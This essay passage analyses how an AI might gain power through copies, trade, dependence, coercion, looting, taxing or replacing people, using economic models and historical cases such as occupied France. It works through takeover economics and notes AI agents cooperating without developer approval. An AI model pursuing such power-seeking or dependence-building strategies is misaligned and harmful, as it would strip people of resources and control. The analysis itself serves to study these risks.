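Much larger teams have since succeeded. In September 2026, about 10,000 agents running on an unreleased OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the work took about 88 hours, 2.7 million messages and 130 billion tokens. That is about 270 messages per agent, or three an hour, so the agents mostly worked without talking to one another.

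OpenAI's staff did some of the coordinating. They asked some groups of agents to prove that the flow stays smooth and others to prove that it can break down, and encouraged them to try different approaches. Nearly 100 agents had solved a related problem, the Euler equations, in about 50 hours. OpenAI then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and told them about that solution. It also used Codex, its coding tool, to collect each group's best ideas and pass them on.

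This was division of labor on a large scale, but it does not show how much dividing the work helped. The model was new and much stronger than its predecessors, and OpenAI did not report any attempt by a single agent using the same number of tokens. Imas and colleagues cite Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, who credits coordination among agents with less than 10 percent of recent breakthroughs. Mathematics also suits large teams unusually well, because groups can pursue separate ideas and a computer can check the final proof.

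Software is harder to check in this way. Lin's *Agent swarms and the new model economics* describes a team of agents at the company Cursor that built a web browser from scratch. The browser worked as a proof of concept but was far from polished. Physical production would add long sequences of steps and expensive mistakes. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that far more research would speed up progress only if people or machines could put it all to use in parallel. For example, a million copies of an AI could not finish a five-year test of a chip's durability in a week.

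### Shared blind spots

Copies of one AI may also make the same mistakes. If three checkers each miss one error in ten for unrelated reasons, all three will miss only one in a thousand, but if they are copies that miss the same errors, all three will miss one in ten. Imas and colleagues point to work by Lu Hong and Scott Page showing that a varied group of problem solvers can beat a group of the most able ones, who overlook many of the same things.

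Copies can still catch one another's random errors, as the central coordinators did in Kim and colleagues' study. Giving copies different instructions also helps, and OpenAI's groups explored a range of approaches even though they ran on the same model. But discussion can remove useful differences. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes evidence that pressure to agree can make debating AI agents drop a correct minority view.

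An outside checker is therefore worth more to an AI than the checker's skill alone would suggest. A person or a different AI might find fewer errors overall than a copy would, but still find the ones that every copy misses. This gives an AI some reason to keep trading even when its copies are cheaper and more capable, though it might need only a few outside checkers. It could also try to train some copies to think differently.

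### Whether copies would keep the same goals

Training copies differently might change what they want. The economist Joshua Gans examined a related problem in a 2018 paper on self-regulating artificial general intelligence. Suppose an AI that wants only paperclips could create a specialist AI very good at gaining power. The specialist might take resources for its own purposes, and the paperclip AI might be unable to stop it. The paperclip AI would then face the same control problem people face with AI, and Gans showed that under some conditions it would choose not to create the specialist.

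This is one of the few arguments that an AI might avoid gathering power for its own sake, but it depends on the specialist having a different goal from the AI's. If the AI could make a copy that was better at gaining power and whose only goal was still to make paperclips, it would have little to fear from that copy. The argument is therefore strongest for an AI that does not know how to give its successors its own goals.

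Even exact copies can want different things if their goal refers to themselves. If Omohundro's chess robot wants to win games itself, a copy is a rival for the same computers, but if it wants machines like itself to win, a copy's win also meets its goal. Experience could also lead copies to disagree. A copy that has spent years running a mine will know things the others do not, and may come to judge differently what the mine should be for. AI agents have at times cooperated in ways their developers never approved, so copies that work well together may not be doing what the original AI asked.

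An AI has to choose how alike to keep its copies. Exact copies are more likely to share its goals but also its blind spots, and they have few differences in skill to benefit from. Copies with different training can cover more kinds of work and catch more mistakes, but the AI has less reason to trust them with a power station. If it stopped trusting them, it would have to pay them, watch them or make enforceable agreements with them, much as it would with outsiders.

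## Power gained by trading: wealth and others' dependence

An AI that sells its work to outsiders earns money, which is a general-purpose form of power. If a plumber earns twice as much as a jack-of-all-trades and both save a tenth of their income, the plumber saves twice as much. Specializing is therefore one way to accumulate power, so an AI does not have to choose between the two.

### When money can buy almost anything

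Money is useful for almost any goal only if many people will sell things for it and its owner can count on keeping it. In the zinc example, the AI needs 50 hours of computing time to produce a shipment alone. If many mines compete, it can buy one for about 10 hours. If one company owns all the mines and the AI cannot build its own, the company can charge nearly 50, so the AI's money buys about a fifth as much zinc. The company can also refuse to sell at any price. A blockade has a similar effect, since a merchant in a besieged port may have plenty of money but nothing to buy.

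Savings can also become unusable while their owner still formally holds them. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Western governments froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves, roughly half the total. In an essay on interest.co.nz, the economist Barry Eichengreen describes finance as a major new area for this kind of pressure, because international financial markets were largely inactive in the 1930s and early 1940s.

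An AI's savings could be even more exposed. A bank could close the AI's account, and if the law did not let it own property, a person or company would have to hold its money. Its wealth would give it power only while the bank or holder cooperated. The AI might therefore have reason to spend its money on things that work without anyone's permission, such as its own chips and power stations.

### Hirschman's two effects

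In *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), the economist Albert Hirschman distinguished two ways trade can give one country power over another. Through the *supply effect*, imports make a country stronger, for example by providing oil and copper for its army. The *influence effect* comes from the ability to stop trading. If its partner would suffer badly from losing the trade, the country can demand something in return for continuing it.

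If trade stopped, a country would lose its gains from trade and also bear the cost of adjusting. The influence effect therefore comes from the same benefits that make trade attractive. Both sides can gain from trade even when one needs it much more than the other.

In the example of designs and reports, suppose a person works 40 hours a week and sells 20 reports to the AI at 6 designs each. The person gets 120 designs a week, compared with 40 from working alone. The AI saves 4 designs on each report, so each side gains 80 designs a week. But if trade stops, the person loses two-thirds of their income, while the AI loses less than five minutes of its time a week.

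The AI can therefore demand any favor the person minds less than losing 80 designs a week, such as a vote or a promise not to work for a rival. The person gains very little leverage by threatening to stop trading. If a second AI offers 5 designs a report, the person can earn 100 designs a week elsewhere and would lose only 20 if the first AI stopped trading. Having another buyer protects the person even if the two sides are not equally productive.

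### Germany and south-eastern Europe

Hirschman's main example was Germany's trade with its smaller neighbors in the 1930s. In 1938, Germany bought 59 percent of Bulgaria's exports and supplied 52 percent of its imports. This trade made up only about 1.5 percent of Germany's imports and 1.1 percent of its exports. Germany could replace Bulgaria fairly easily, but Bulgaria had no other customer comparable to Germany.

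Germany often paid more than the world price for its neighbors' crops, which gave their farmers and exporters an interest in keeping Germany as a customer. Much of the trade also ran through clearing agreements, in which the seller's country received a credit in Berlin instead of foreign currency it could spend anywhere. Bulgaria, for example, could use its credit only for German goods, so its export earnings gave it much less general-purpose power.

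These figures do not show that Germany planned all of this dependence. Other countries were buying less during the Depression, which would have raised Germany's share anyway. Dependence also did not guarantee obedience. Germany was Yugoslavia's largest trading partner, but in March 1941 Yugoslav officers overthrew the government two days after it joined Germany's alliance, and Germany then invaded.

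Hirschman advised small countries not to do too much of their trade with any one large country. To measure how concentrated a country's trade is, he devised an index based on the sum of the squares of each partner's share. A country that sells half its exports to one partner and a tenth to each of five others scores 0.25 + 5 × 0.01, or 0.30, while one that sells equally to six partners scores about 0.17. Hirschman took the square root of this sum, which does not change the ranking. The index does not measure how easily a country could find other partners.

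### Threats that work together

Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026), in *A Framework for Geoeconomics*, turn Hirschman's idea into a formal model. Buyers receive goods first and pay later, and courts can recover only part of an unpaid bill. A supplier's main protection is to refuse future orders from anyone who cheats. A buyer will therefore pay only if

θpx ≤ β(V − V′)

where px is the bill, θ is the fraction the buyer can get away with not paying, and β is the weight the buyer gives to the future. V is the value of its future business with all its suppliers, and V′ is what that business would be worth without this supplier.

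Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government could gain 10 by defaulting on a foreign bank whose future loans are worth 8 to it, so the bank refuses to lend. The government could also gain 5 by not paying for machine parts, but future parts are worth 15 to it, so the parts maker sells. Now suppose a powerful country gets both companies to punish any default together. The government would gain 15 by cheating both but lose 23, so it pays both and the bank can safely lend.

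Because the powerful country has made a useful loan possible, it can ask for something in return, such as money, a tariff on a rival's goods or a political concession. The borrowing government will agree as long as the loan is worth more to it than what it gives up. Clayton and colleagues apply the model to China's Belt and Road Initiative, which combines loans to developing countries with other trade. The borrowers comply voluntarily, so someone looking only for force or theft would miss this kind of power. An AI that supplied a town with both credit and electricity could use the same kind of power.

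Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026), in *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation*, estimate how much a country would lose if it were cut off. The first step is to calculate how much more its imports of some good would cost. If the threatening country controls a share s of those imports, their effective price is multiplied by

(1 ÷ (1 − s))^(1/(σ − 1))

where σ measures how easily buyers can switch between foreign suppliers. The table uses the paper's values for σ, which are 6 for goods and 1.78 for financial services.

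| Share of imports cut off | Price multiplier, goods | Price multiplier, financial services |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.02 | 1.14 |
| 50% | 1.15 | 2.4 |
| 85% | 1.46 | 11 |
| 95% | 1.82 | 47 |

The last few percent of market share matter most, because buyers then have almost no other supplier. *Understanding Geoeconomics in a Volatile World* (2026), written by the same economists for a general audience, argues that an alternative supplier with even 10 percent of the market can protect a medium-sized country from much of the pressure. The table gives reason for some caution, since an elevenfold price increase would still be very painful for a country with few banks of its own. The full calculation also allows for domestic suppliers, which reduce the loss. But it assumes that buyers have time to adjust, so a sudden cutoff could hurt more.

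Clayton and colleagues estimate that in 2019 finance was an important source of American power, while almost all of China's power came from manufacturing. They note that such broad categories can hide China's control of particular materials, such as rare earths.

### China's rare-earth restrictions

Rare earths are 17 metals, some of which go into the strong magnets in electric cars, wind turbines and missiles. China mines most of the world's supply and refines more than 90 percent of it, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). In April 2025, China began to require a license for each export of seven of these metals. In October, it announced controls on five more, and on foreign products made with Chinese rare earths. The United States had long used similar rules for computer chips.

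China suspended the October controls for a year under a deal that followed a summit between Xi Jinping and Donald Trump. In November 2026, it extended the suspension by only two months, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). The April license requirement stayed in force. Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) reports that China also suspended, until January 27, 2027, its ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, but still bars sales to American military users.

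Short suspensions let China keep selling while reminding its customers that it could stop, which is what Hirschman meant by the influence effect. But it is hard to tell how much China gained from the threat, because the United States had threats of its own. *International Power* (2025) models this kind of bargaining, in which the target can retaliate. In the model, the outcome depends on which side relies more on the other's goods, and goods that are hard to replace count most.

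Using such a threat can also weaken it. After 2014, Russia developed its own payment system and connected to Chinese ones. Clayton and colleagues think this helps explain why the financial sanctions imposed after 2022 had a somewhat muted effect. They conclude that a dominant country can gain by credibly limiting its own demands, because its partners then have less reason to look for alternatives. An AI that many people depended on might treat them well for the same reason. It would then be behaving well to keep its power, and could stop if its customers lost their alternatives.

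### Two views of AIs that grow rich

Matthew Barnett, who writes on the economics of AI, sees lawful wealth as a reason for optimism. An AI that wanted paperclips could take a job and spend its wages on them. An extremely skilled AI would earn higher wages and would not need a violent takeover, which might fail. The AI would not need to share people's values exactly, as long as it lived under laws and could make agreements. People could live on their capital and government welfare, much as retired people do now.

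Barnett gives two reasons why AIs would respect people's property. They would need a stable legal system for their own plans. Each AI would also expect newer models to make it obsolete one day, and if it had helped to rob the old and weak, it might then be robbed itself. The second reason is weaker for an AI whose successors share its goals, because it could be happy for them to take over its property.

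In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) expect a much worse outcome from similar economic competition. They argue that economies and governments serve people partly because they need people's work. Workers can strike, and a state that relies on taxes from their wages has a reason to keep them productive and reasonably content. If AIs do the work, a strike costs an employer little and the state can tax AI profits instead, so people lose what Hirschman called the influence effect.

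AIs can gain power through trade without any of them planning to. Companies that insist on close human oversight may lose to companies that let AIs decide faster. As AI businesses grow richer, they can spend more on influencing laws and public opinion, and the new laws can make them richer still.

People could prosper and lose influence at the same time, even if nobody steals anything. Suppose people own 90 percent of all wealth and AIs own 10 percent. If people's wealth grows by 5 percent a year and the AIs' by 20 percent, the AIs own more than half after 17 years. After 30 years, people are more than four times as rich as at the start, but their share of all wealth has fallen to 14 percent.

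Kulveit and colleagues call this *relative disempowerment*. In *absolute disempowerment*, people struggle to meet even basic needs, for example because AIs have bid up the price of land and energy. Barnett's retired people are safest if they own their homes and the law still protects them.

In both views, AIs gain wealth through ordinary work and trade. The views differ over whether people's legal rights would survive once AIs had most of the wealth. Barnett expects AIs to want to preserve the law, while Kulveit and colleagues expect economic power to change it. AIs could want secure property and still support lower welfare payments or higher taxes on idle land, so Barnett's argument gives people more reason to expect safety from robbery than from unfavorable laws.

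The pessimistic view also assumes that people won't stop the process while they still can. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual disempowerment scenarios, points out that these scenarios assume uninterrupted technological progress. In the calculation above, people own most of the wealth for 16 years, and could use that time to tax AI businesses or limit what those businesses own. Kulveit and colleagues reply that competition between companies and between states would make such limits hard to keep.

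Even on Barnett's view, an AI that trades still seeks power. Trade gives it a peaceful way to gain power and spares it the work of supplying everything itself. Omohundro's chess robot might buy extra computers instead of breaking into other people's, but it would still try to get as many as it could.

Trade can also give an AI a reason to make others depend on it. Clayton and colleagues show that a dominant country may subsidize its exports so that foreign buyers come to rely on them, much as Germany overpaid for its neighbors' crops. An AI might likewise sell electricity below cost until the town's other power company closed, then demand higher prices or obedience. Ordinary firms sometimes sell below cost to charge more later, so people could not tell from the low price alone which the AI wanted.

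## Trading compared with taking

An AI that ties customers to it with loans or cheap electricity still gets what it wants by agreement. It might get more by force, however large its gains over isolation. Taking pays when

value seized − cost of fighting − cost of guarding − lost future output > value of continued trade

Suppose an AI buys copper from a mine, and doing so will save it $100 million over the next ten years compared with using its next-best supplier. The mine is worth $300 million. Seizing it would cost $60 million in fighting and expected punishment, and guarding it would cost $50 million. Some miners would leave and the rest would work less well, costing the AI another $120 million in lost copper. Taking the mine would then gain the AI $70 million, so it does better to keep buying. But if cheap drones cut the cost of seizing and guarding the mine from $110 million to $40 million,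 taking it would gain the AI $140 million, which is more than it saves by buying.

The owners could still keep the mine by offering the AI discounts worth more than $40 million, so the threat of seizure may be the reason for a low price in a peaceful sale.

### Producing and fighting

The cost of seizing the mine depends on how well its owners arm themselves, which depends in turn on how well armed they expect the AI to be. The economist Jack Hirshleifer studied this kind of choice by treating fighting as another way to make a living. In a simple version of the model, each side divides its effort between producing goods and producing weapons. All the goods go into one pot, and the first side's share of the pot is

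G₁ ÷ (G₁ + G₂)

where G₁ and G₂ are the two sides' efforts on weapons. If each side has 100 units of effort, each does best to spend 50 on weapons. Together they make 100 units of goods and get 50 each. They would have had 100 each if neither had armed, but a side that disarmed alone would lose everything.

An AI might have much better weapons. If each unit of its effort on weapons counts as much as e units of people's effort, its share becomes eG₁ ÷ (eG₁ + G₂).

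| e | AI's effort on weapons | People's effort on weapons | AI's goods | People's goods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 4 | 33 | 67 | 67 | 33 |
| 100 | 9 | 91 | 91 | 9 |

Even when its weapons are 100 times as effective, the AI gets less than the 100 units it could have made in an unarmed peace, because people spend so much effort on defense that they produce little worth taking. But this AI starts with half of the 200 units of resources. If it started with only 10 and people had the other 190, it would end up with 91, about nine times what it could make by itself. Fighting is therefore most tempting for an agent that owns little and fights very well.

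The model leaves out bargaining. Since a battle would destroy some of the goods, both sides could gain by splitting the pot in the proportions they expect from a battle. They would still spend resources on weapons, and the better-armed side would still get better terms.

### Treaties and battles in North America

Anderson and McChesney's *Raid or Trade?* (1994) uses similar reasoning to explain why the United States at first mostly bargained with Native Americans for land and later mostly fought them for it. War is costly for both sides, so both should usually prefer a settlement. According to the International Center for Law & Economics' summary of the paper, treaties were frequent and battles rare until about 1830. According to Reason's *The War-Treaty Ratio*, treaties far outnumbered battles in every decade from 1790 to 1840. Over the next thirty years battles outnumbered treaties, and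 after the army grew during the Civil War, battles rose sharply and treaties ceased.

Anderson and McChesney's main explanation is a change in who paid for war. Before the 1840s, settlers who wanted land usually had to fight for it themselves or rely on local militias. The standing army that the United States built up during the Mexican War let them pass most of the cost to other people. To use invented numbers, suppose 1,000 settlers could seize land worth $100 each in a war costing $1 million. If they paid for the war themselves, each would spend $1,000 to gain $100. If five million taxpayers shared the bill, each would pay 20 cents, and the settlers would want the war even though it would leave the country $900,000 poorer. Thomas Jefferson complained in 1792 that a war to satisfy a few intruders on Native land would cost everyone else a thousand times the value of the intruders' settlements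 in taxes.

Anderson and McChesney also allowed for population growth and newly settled land. According to the libertarian Mises Institute's *The Standing Army*, they estimated that the army's effect was almost 12 more battles a year from the Mexican War and around 25 more from the buildup before and during the Civil War.

The Acadians, French settlers around the Bay of Fundy, seem to fit this explanation. They had hardly any government and no army, and they lived at peace with their Mi'kmaq neighbors for more than a century. The peace ended when outside forces arrived. In 1755, the British army and navy began deporting at least 7,000 Acadians, whose land British colonists wanted. But the Acadians mostly farmed salt marshes they had drained themselves, so they may also have had less reason than other settlers to fight over land.

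Later evidence gives less support to the army's role. Del Angel, Hess and Weidenmier (2022), in *European Recessions and Native American Conflict*, found that in the western United States from 1869 to 1890, the army's size had no significant effect on the probability of conflict, while immigration combined with railroad access raised it by about 46 percent. The study does not test what happened when the army first appeared, because a standing army existed throughout the period. The result also fits the broader idea that costs and benefits matter, since settlers raised the demand for land and their towns gave the army bases for supplying its troops.

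Militias were not always peaceful either. In 1864, Colorado volunteers who had enlisted for 100 days massacred Cheyenne people camped at Sand Creek under army protection, and an army court of inquiry condemned them. History News Network's *False Premises in a False Narrative Built on False Evidence* (2010) uses this case against Thomas DiLorenzo, who had blamed the federal government for most of the violence in the West. The massacre is a reason to doubt that settlers kept the peace whenever they had to do their own fighting, though one case cannot refute a claim about how often militias fought.

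A more basic problem is that a treaty could itself be a way of taking land. By the twentieth century, the United States had paid some $800 million for Native land, according to the Independent Institute, which published DiLorenzo's essay. In 1851, for example, the Santee Sioux sold 24 million acres in Minnesota for $1.41 million, or about 6 cents an acre, when the government charged settlers at least $1.25. The government then failed to pay as agreed, and in 1862 the hungry Sioux tried to take the land back by force. In California, more than 100 nations signed treaties in 1851 and 1852, giving up about 66.5 million acres and keeping 8.5 million. The Senate rejected the treaties and kept them secret, and the nations lost the land without payment. Anyone who counted signed treaties would record them all as peaceful exchanges.

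Pardini and Espinola-Arredondo (2020) therefore replace the choice between trade and war with a model in which settlers can also use violence to lower the price. They find that settlers do so, much as the copper buyer could use its drones to get a discount. Spirling (2014), in *US Treaties with American Indians a Product of Power Differential*, likewise links treaty terms to relative power. He finds that the wording of agreements from 1784 to 1911 became harsher over the nineteenth century. According to the Encyclopedia of the Great Plains, neither colonizing power was strong enough in the earlier period to defeat the Native nations, and treaties were the practical alternative. After 1812 the balance of population shifted, and officials often obtained consent through fraud and duress.

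Trade and dispossession happened at the same time partly because different colonists wanted different things. Fur traders needed Native hunters and their knowledge, and would have lost both by driving the hunters away. Farmers wanted the land and meant to work it themselves.

### Looting, taxing and paying in advance

Thompson asks what would restrain an AI that nobody could punish. In his simplest model, the AI trades only because people would punish theft. He then supposes that the AI is too strong to punish but that people can move to the territory of a rival AI that would take less. If the local AI takes everything, people leave with their skills and machines. The AI may therefore do better to take only part of what they make, so that they stay.

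People with nowhere to go may get similar treatment, for a reason Thompson takes from the economist Mancur Olson. A roving bandit takes everything he finds, because anything he leaves will go to the next bandit. A bandit who controls a territory can come back every year, so he gains by leaving people enough to plant another crop. Coram (2006), in *An asymmetric dynamic struggle between pirates and producers*, reaches a similar result in a model where a pirate does best to "farm" the producer.

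In Thompson's version, the AI can either loot people once or tax them every year. Four quantities decide which is better:

- S is what the AI gets in the first year by taking everything.
- T is what it gets each year by taxing.
- s is what it can take in each year after looting, when people have less reason to produce.
- δ, between 0 and 1, is the value to the AI now of getting one unit next year instead of this year.

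Taxing forever is worth T + δT + δ²T and so on, which adds up to T ÷ (1 − δ). Looting is worth S + δs ÷ (1 − δ). Taxing is at least as good when

δ(S − s) ≥ S − T

The right side is the extra amount the AI gets this year by looting. The left side is the fall in its income from next year on, discounted by one year. Suppose people have 100 tonnes of zinc. The AI could tax them 40 tonnes a year, or seize all 100 now and take only 10 a year afterwards. Taxing then requires 90δ to be at least 60, so δ must be at least two-thirds. The same condition applies when people can flee, but s is then what the AI can take from the people who stay.

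The AI never trades in either case. Thompson assumes that E, its yearly payoff from buying zinc, is even smaller than s, so it always prefers taxing to buying. He calls the tax a kind of theft because people get nothing in return. He extends the argument to slavery, where a patient AI would feed, educate and provide medical care for its slaves whenever this raised the value of their work enough. Self-interest then gives the AI a reason to keep people alive and productive, but not to pay them or leave them free.

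The low value of E is an assumption. People who expect to be paid may work harder and build better mines than people who expect to be taxed. If payment raised output enough, E would be greater than T and the AI would buy its zinc. Thompson makes a similar point when he suggests that an AI might promise to limit its tax so that people would produce more.

Thompson also expects an AI to be patient, because it can back itself up and has no natural lifespan. Some safety researchers have proposed giving AIs short-term goals so that they have less reason to seek power or resist shutdown. In Thompson's model, such goals could instead make a strong AI prefer looting. Even a patient AI may loot if it has good uses for resources now. If it can invest zinc and have 60 percent more a year later, a tonne next year is worth only 0.625 tonnes now. This is below the two-thirds threshold in the example, so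 the AI loots. It may also loot if it expects a rival to take its territory soon.

Thompson's last model gives the AI only one chance to deal with people, so it has no future taxes to protect. The AI would steal any zinc that people stockpiled for sale, so they make only enough for themselves and offer to produce more if the AI pays first. With no surplus to steal, the AI has to choose between paying in advance and using its time elsewhere.

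Let E be the value of buying the zinc and I the value of ignoring people. The zinc arrives after the payment, so the AI discounts E by a factor β and pays when βE is at least I. If E is 50 and I is 30, it pays when β is at least 0.6. People deliver the zinc because otherwise the AI would recover its advance by taking what little they have. Thompson bases this argument on Peter Leeson's work on bandits in precolonial west central Africa.

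This is the only one of Thompson's models in which an AI that nobody can punish chooses to trade. The incentive to trade protects only what people have yet to make, so the AI could still take an existing mine or power station. The AI in this model also cannot threaten people into working. If it could do so easily, it might not need to pay them in advance.

### When replacing people pays better

In all these models, the AI needs people to produce the zinc. It might instead remove them and run the mine with its own copies, as farmers replaced the Native Americans whose land they took. Let K be the one-time cost of removing people and building machines to do their work. Let R be what the mine then yields each year, after the cost of running the copies and machines. If the AI also seizes the existing zinc, and the new operation starts in the second year, replacing people is worth

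S − K + δR ÷ (1 − δ)

The table uses the earlier values for S, T and s, with E = 8, K = 300 and R = 60. It shows the total value of each choice in tonnes of zinc.

| δ | Trade | Loot | Tax | Replace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 16 | 110 | 80 | −140 |
| 0.9 | 80 | 190 | 400 | 340 |
| 0.95 | 160 | 290 | 800 | 940 |

An impatient AI loots, a more patient one taxes, and a very patient one replaces people. Thompson argues that the worst outcome occurs only when people can neither punish the AI nor leave, and the AI is impatient. But once replacement is possible, patience no longer protects people, because the AI pays K only once and gets the higher yield every year. The more it cares about the future, the more attractive replacement becomes.

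For an extremely patient AI, the choice depends almost entirely on whether R is greater than T. In the example, people produce 100 tonnes and keep 60 to live on and to make further work worthwhile. If copies and machines can produce the same 100 tonnes while using up less than 60, the AI gets more by replacing people than by taxing them. The same comparison limits wages when an AI can copy itself, but here people could also lose the mine. If the AI has a better use for the land than mining zinc, R is higher still.

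An AI does worse by replacing people than by taxing them if they can do the work more cheaply than machines, or if removing them costs enough. If people could sabotage the mine, or a rival AI were likely to attack during the fighting, K might be 1,000 instead of 300. An AI with a δ of 0.95 would then tax people instead of replacing them, though one with a δ of 0.99 would still replace them. The AI could also tax people while replacing them is expensive, then remove them once better robots have made it cheap.

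Thompson briefly considers an AI that needs nothing from people but harms them as a side effect, for example by polluting their air. He suggests that people could pay it to stop, and that they would be willing to pay more if the harm were worse. But this works only if they have something the AI wants and could not easily make or take for itself.

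## Whether conquering an industrial economy pays

A state that conquers an industrial country gains only if the country keeps producing, just as an AI that seized a mine would gain only if the mine did. In *The Great Illusion* (1910), the British writer Norman Angell argued that such a conquest could not make the conqueror richer. Raiders could once carry off gold and cattle, but modern wealth rests largely on credit and contracts, which lose their value when people stop trusting them. If a German army emptied the Bank of England, the panic would ruin German banks and merchants too, because they did so much business with British ones. Annexing a province would bring little, since its people would still own their farms and factories, and killing or expelling them would destroy the invader's own market.

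Angell thought war was irrational but did not claim it was impossible. As the World Peace Foundation's *The Great Illusion 114 Years On* explains, he blamed war on common but naive beliefs about power. Many people nonetheless thought he was refuted when war broke out four years later. Jones (1915) made a better objection in *The Economics of War and Conquest*, where he argued that a conqueror could gain something, but considerably less than the war would cost. The Spectator (1933) similarly judged that Angell's early editions went too far but that his main argument held.

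### What ruthless occupiers obtained

In *Does Conquest Pay?* (1996), the political scientist Peter Liberman asked only whether an industrial country is worth having once an army controls it. He left out the cost of the fighting, sanctions by other states and the strategic value of the territory. He accepted that conquest usually doesn't pay when the costs of fighting and sanctions are included, so he and Jones do not really disagree.

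Many scholars expected an occupier to lose money because strikes, sabotage and guerrilla war would use up whatever it seized. Liberman replied that the amount of resistance depends on how harshly the occupier punishes it. He argued that an industrial country has more to take than a poor one, and that most of its people buy their food, so an occupier can make them work by threatening them with hunger. He added that modern communications help the police as well as the resistance.

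Two of Liberman's five cases went badly for the occupiers at first. In the First World War, Germany gained little from occupying Belgium and Luxembourg. In January 1923, French and Belgian troops entered the Ruhr, Germany's main coal district, to collect unpaid reparations. Miners and railway workers refused to cooperate, and the German government paid them to stay idle. The government gave up in September, and the mine owners then agreed to deliver coal. Liberman argues that both occupations failed because the occupiers were not ruthless enough. This explanation risks being circular unless ruthlessness can be measured apart from its results. Germany was already harsh enough to deport about 120,000 Belgian workers in 1916 and 1917.

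Japan's empire was different because Japan built much of the industry it used there. It built railways, mines and power stations in Korea and Manchuria, and such investments take years to pay for themselves. Liberman counts the empire as a gain overall, but says that too short a time horizon is one reason a conquest may fail to pay.

Nazi Germany's occupation of western Europe is his strongest case. Scherner and White's *Paying for Hitler's War* reports that France and the Netherlands each delivered between a third and a half of their industrial output to Germany, while Denmark delivered about a tenth. The historian Hein Klemann estimates in *Exploitation and destruction in Nazi-occupied Europe* that, counting loot and forced labor, all the occupied countries together covered 28.6 percent of Germany's war costs.

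This was a huge sum, but less than Germany could have obtained from an equally large economy of its own. Klemann calculates that western Europe alone would have supplied about 40 percent of Germany's needs if it had contributed in proportion to its size. His figures imply that it supplied about 18 percent, a little under half that share, not counting loot and forced labor. This is close to Liberman's rule of thumb that a conquered country is worth at least half as much economically as a committed ally.

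### How France paid

France was the largest contributor. *How Occupied France Financed Its Own Exploitation in World War II* (Occhino, Oosterlinck and White, 2006) describes how Germany collected the money. After the armistice of June 1940, Germany charged France 400 million francs a day for the occupation, far more than the occupation cost. It lowered the charge to 300 million in May 1941, partly because it had not managed to spend it all. In December 1942, with the war in the Soviet Union going badly, it raised the charge to 500 million.

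Germany also set the exchange rate at 20 francs to the mark, which overvalued the mark by 50 percent or more. A coat priced at 400 francs therefore cost a German buyer 20 marks instead of about 30.

| Year | Payments (billion francs) | Share of French GDP | State spending paid from taxes | From borrowing | From new money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1940 | 82 | 19.5% | 25% | 27% | 44% |
| 1941 | 144 | 36.8% | 30% | 35% | 34% |
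| 1942 | 157 | 36.9% | 36% | 26% | 40% |
| 1943 | 274 | 55.5% | 30% | 35% | 38% |
| 1944 | 206 | 27.9% | 30% | 53% | 15% |

The occupation lasted for only part of 1940 and 1944. The last three columns cover all French state spending, not only the payments to Germany, and do not add up to exactly 100 percent. The GDP figures leave out the black market, so they overstate the burden. If the black market added a fifth to output, the share for 1943 would be 46 percent.

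If the German army wanted French trucks, it paid the manufacturer from an account at the Bank of France, which created the francs and charged them to the French government. The manufacturer and its workers then had more money to spend, but France had no more goods for them to buy, because the trucks had gone to Germany. To keep prices from soaring, the French government froze wages, controlled prices and rationed goods. It also sold bonds to the public and used the proceeds to repay the Bank of France. Officials called this "the circuit". They restricted the stock market and pressed banks to buy the bonds, and short-term government bonds rose from a third of bank portfolios in 1938 to 90 percent by the end of 1943.

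The French people who bought these bonds had in effect paid for the trucks, in return for their own government's promise to repay them. After the liberation, rapid inflation destroyed much of that promise's value. The national debt fell from 181 percent of GDP in 1944 to 51 percent in 1950.

Angell had expected confiscation to destroy a country's credit and leave the conqueror with little. In occupied France, Germany used the credit system to confiscate. This worked because the occupiers left the central bank, the tax offices and the government running, and because each firm that sold to Germany received real francs. An individual manufacturer could profit from the occupation because the country as a whole bore the loss.

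Occhino and colleagues estimate that France's payments to Germany during the German occupation totaled 111 percent of France's 1939 GDP, after adjusting for inflation. The indemnity France paid after losing to Prussia in 1871 was 25 percent of a year's GDP. Germany's reparations after the First World War came to 83 percent, but Germany defaulted, and it borrowed more from abroad than it paid. According to The Wilson Quarterly (2008), the three economists concluded that France's payments to Germany were probably the most a victor can extract while leaving a state intact.

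The Wilson Quarterly's *Currying Maximum Favor* reports that French leaders also handed over more money and workers than the armistice required, because they expected Germany to win and wanted a good position in the new Europe. Some also feared that direct German rule would be worse. The cost of control was therefore low partly because French leaders expected a German victory. A population that expected its occupier to lose might have cost much more to control.

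### The effect on French production

The payments left France with fewer workers, less investment and less reason to work. By autumn 1943, about 1.4 million French prisoners of war and civilian workers were in Germany. During the war, official wages rose about 60 percent and official prices 150 percent, so an hour's pay bought about a third less. In 1943 and 1944, the meat ration was 18 percent of the prewar level and the bread ration 70 percent.

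Occhino and colleagues used a growth model to compare occupied France with a France that had stayed on its normal path. They found that the war policies cost French households the equivalent of 20 percent of their consumption every year for twenty years. State spending, including the payments to Germany, accounted for about 16 points of this, the missing workers for 3, and wage and price controls for 2.5. They call their estimates lower bounds in the published version, *How Much Can a Victor Force the Vanquished to Pay?* (2008).

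Klemann emphasizes coal and raw materials instead. Legal economic activity in France fell by about half, and he blames Nazi leaders who would not send the occupied countries materials that Germany also needed. France contributed 955 marks per head, compared with 1,667 from the Netherlands and 2,379 from Norway. He does not think sabotage explains the difference. The economists' model has only labor and capital as inputs, so it cannot test his explanation, and both explanations may be right.

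### Taking goods once or taking output every year

Germany faced the choice between looting and taxing that Thompson describes. According to Klemann, looting machines, materials and workers was easier than taxing but destroyed production. When Germany began rounding up western European workers in 1942, two workers hid for every one it caught. Albert Speer, the German armaments minister, eventually protected some French factories from the labor draft because they could not produce more while losing their workers.

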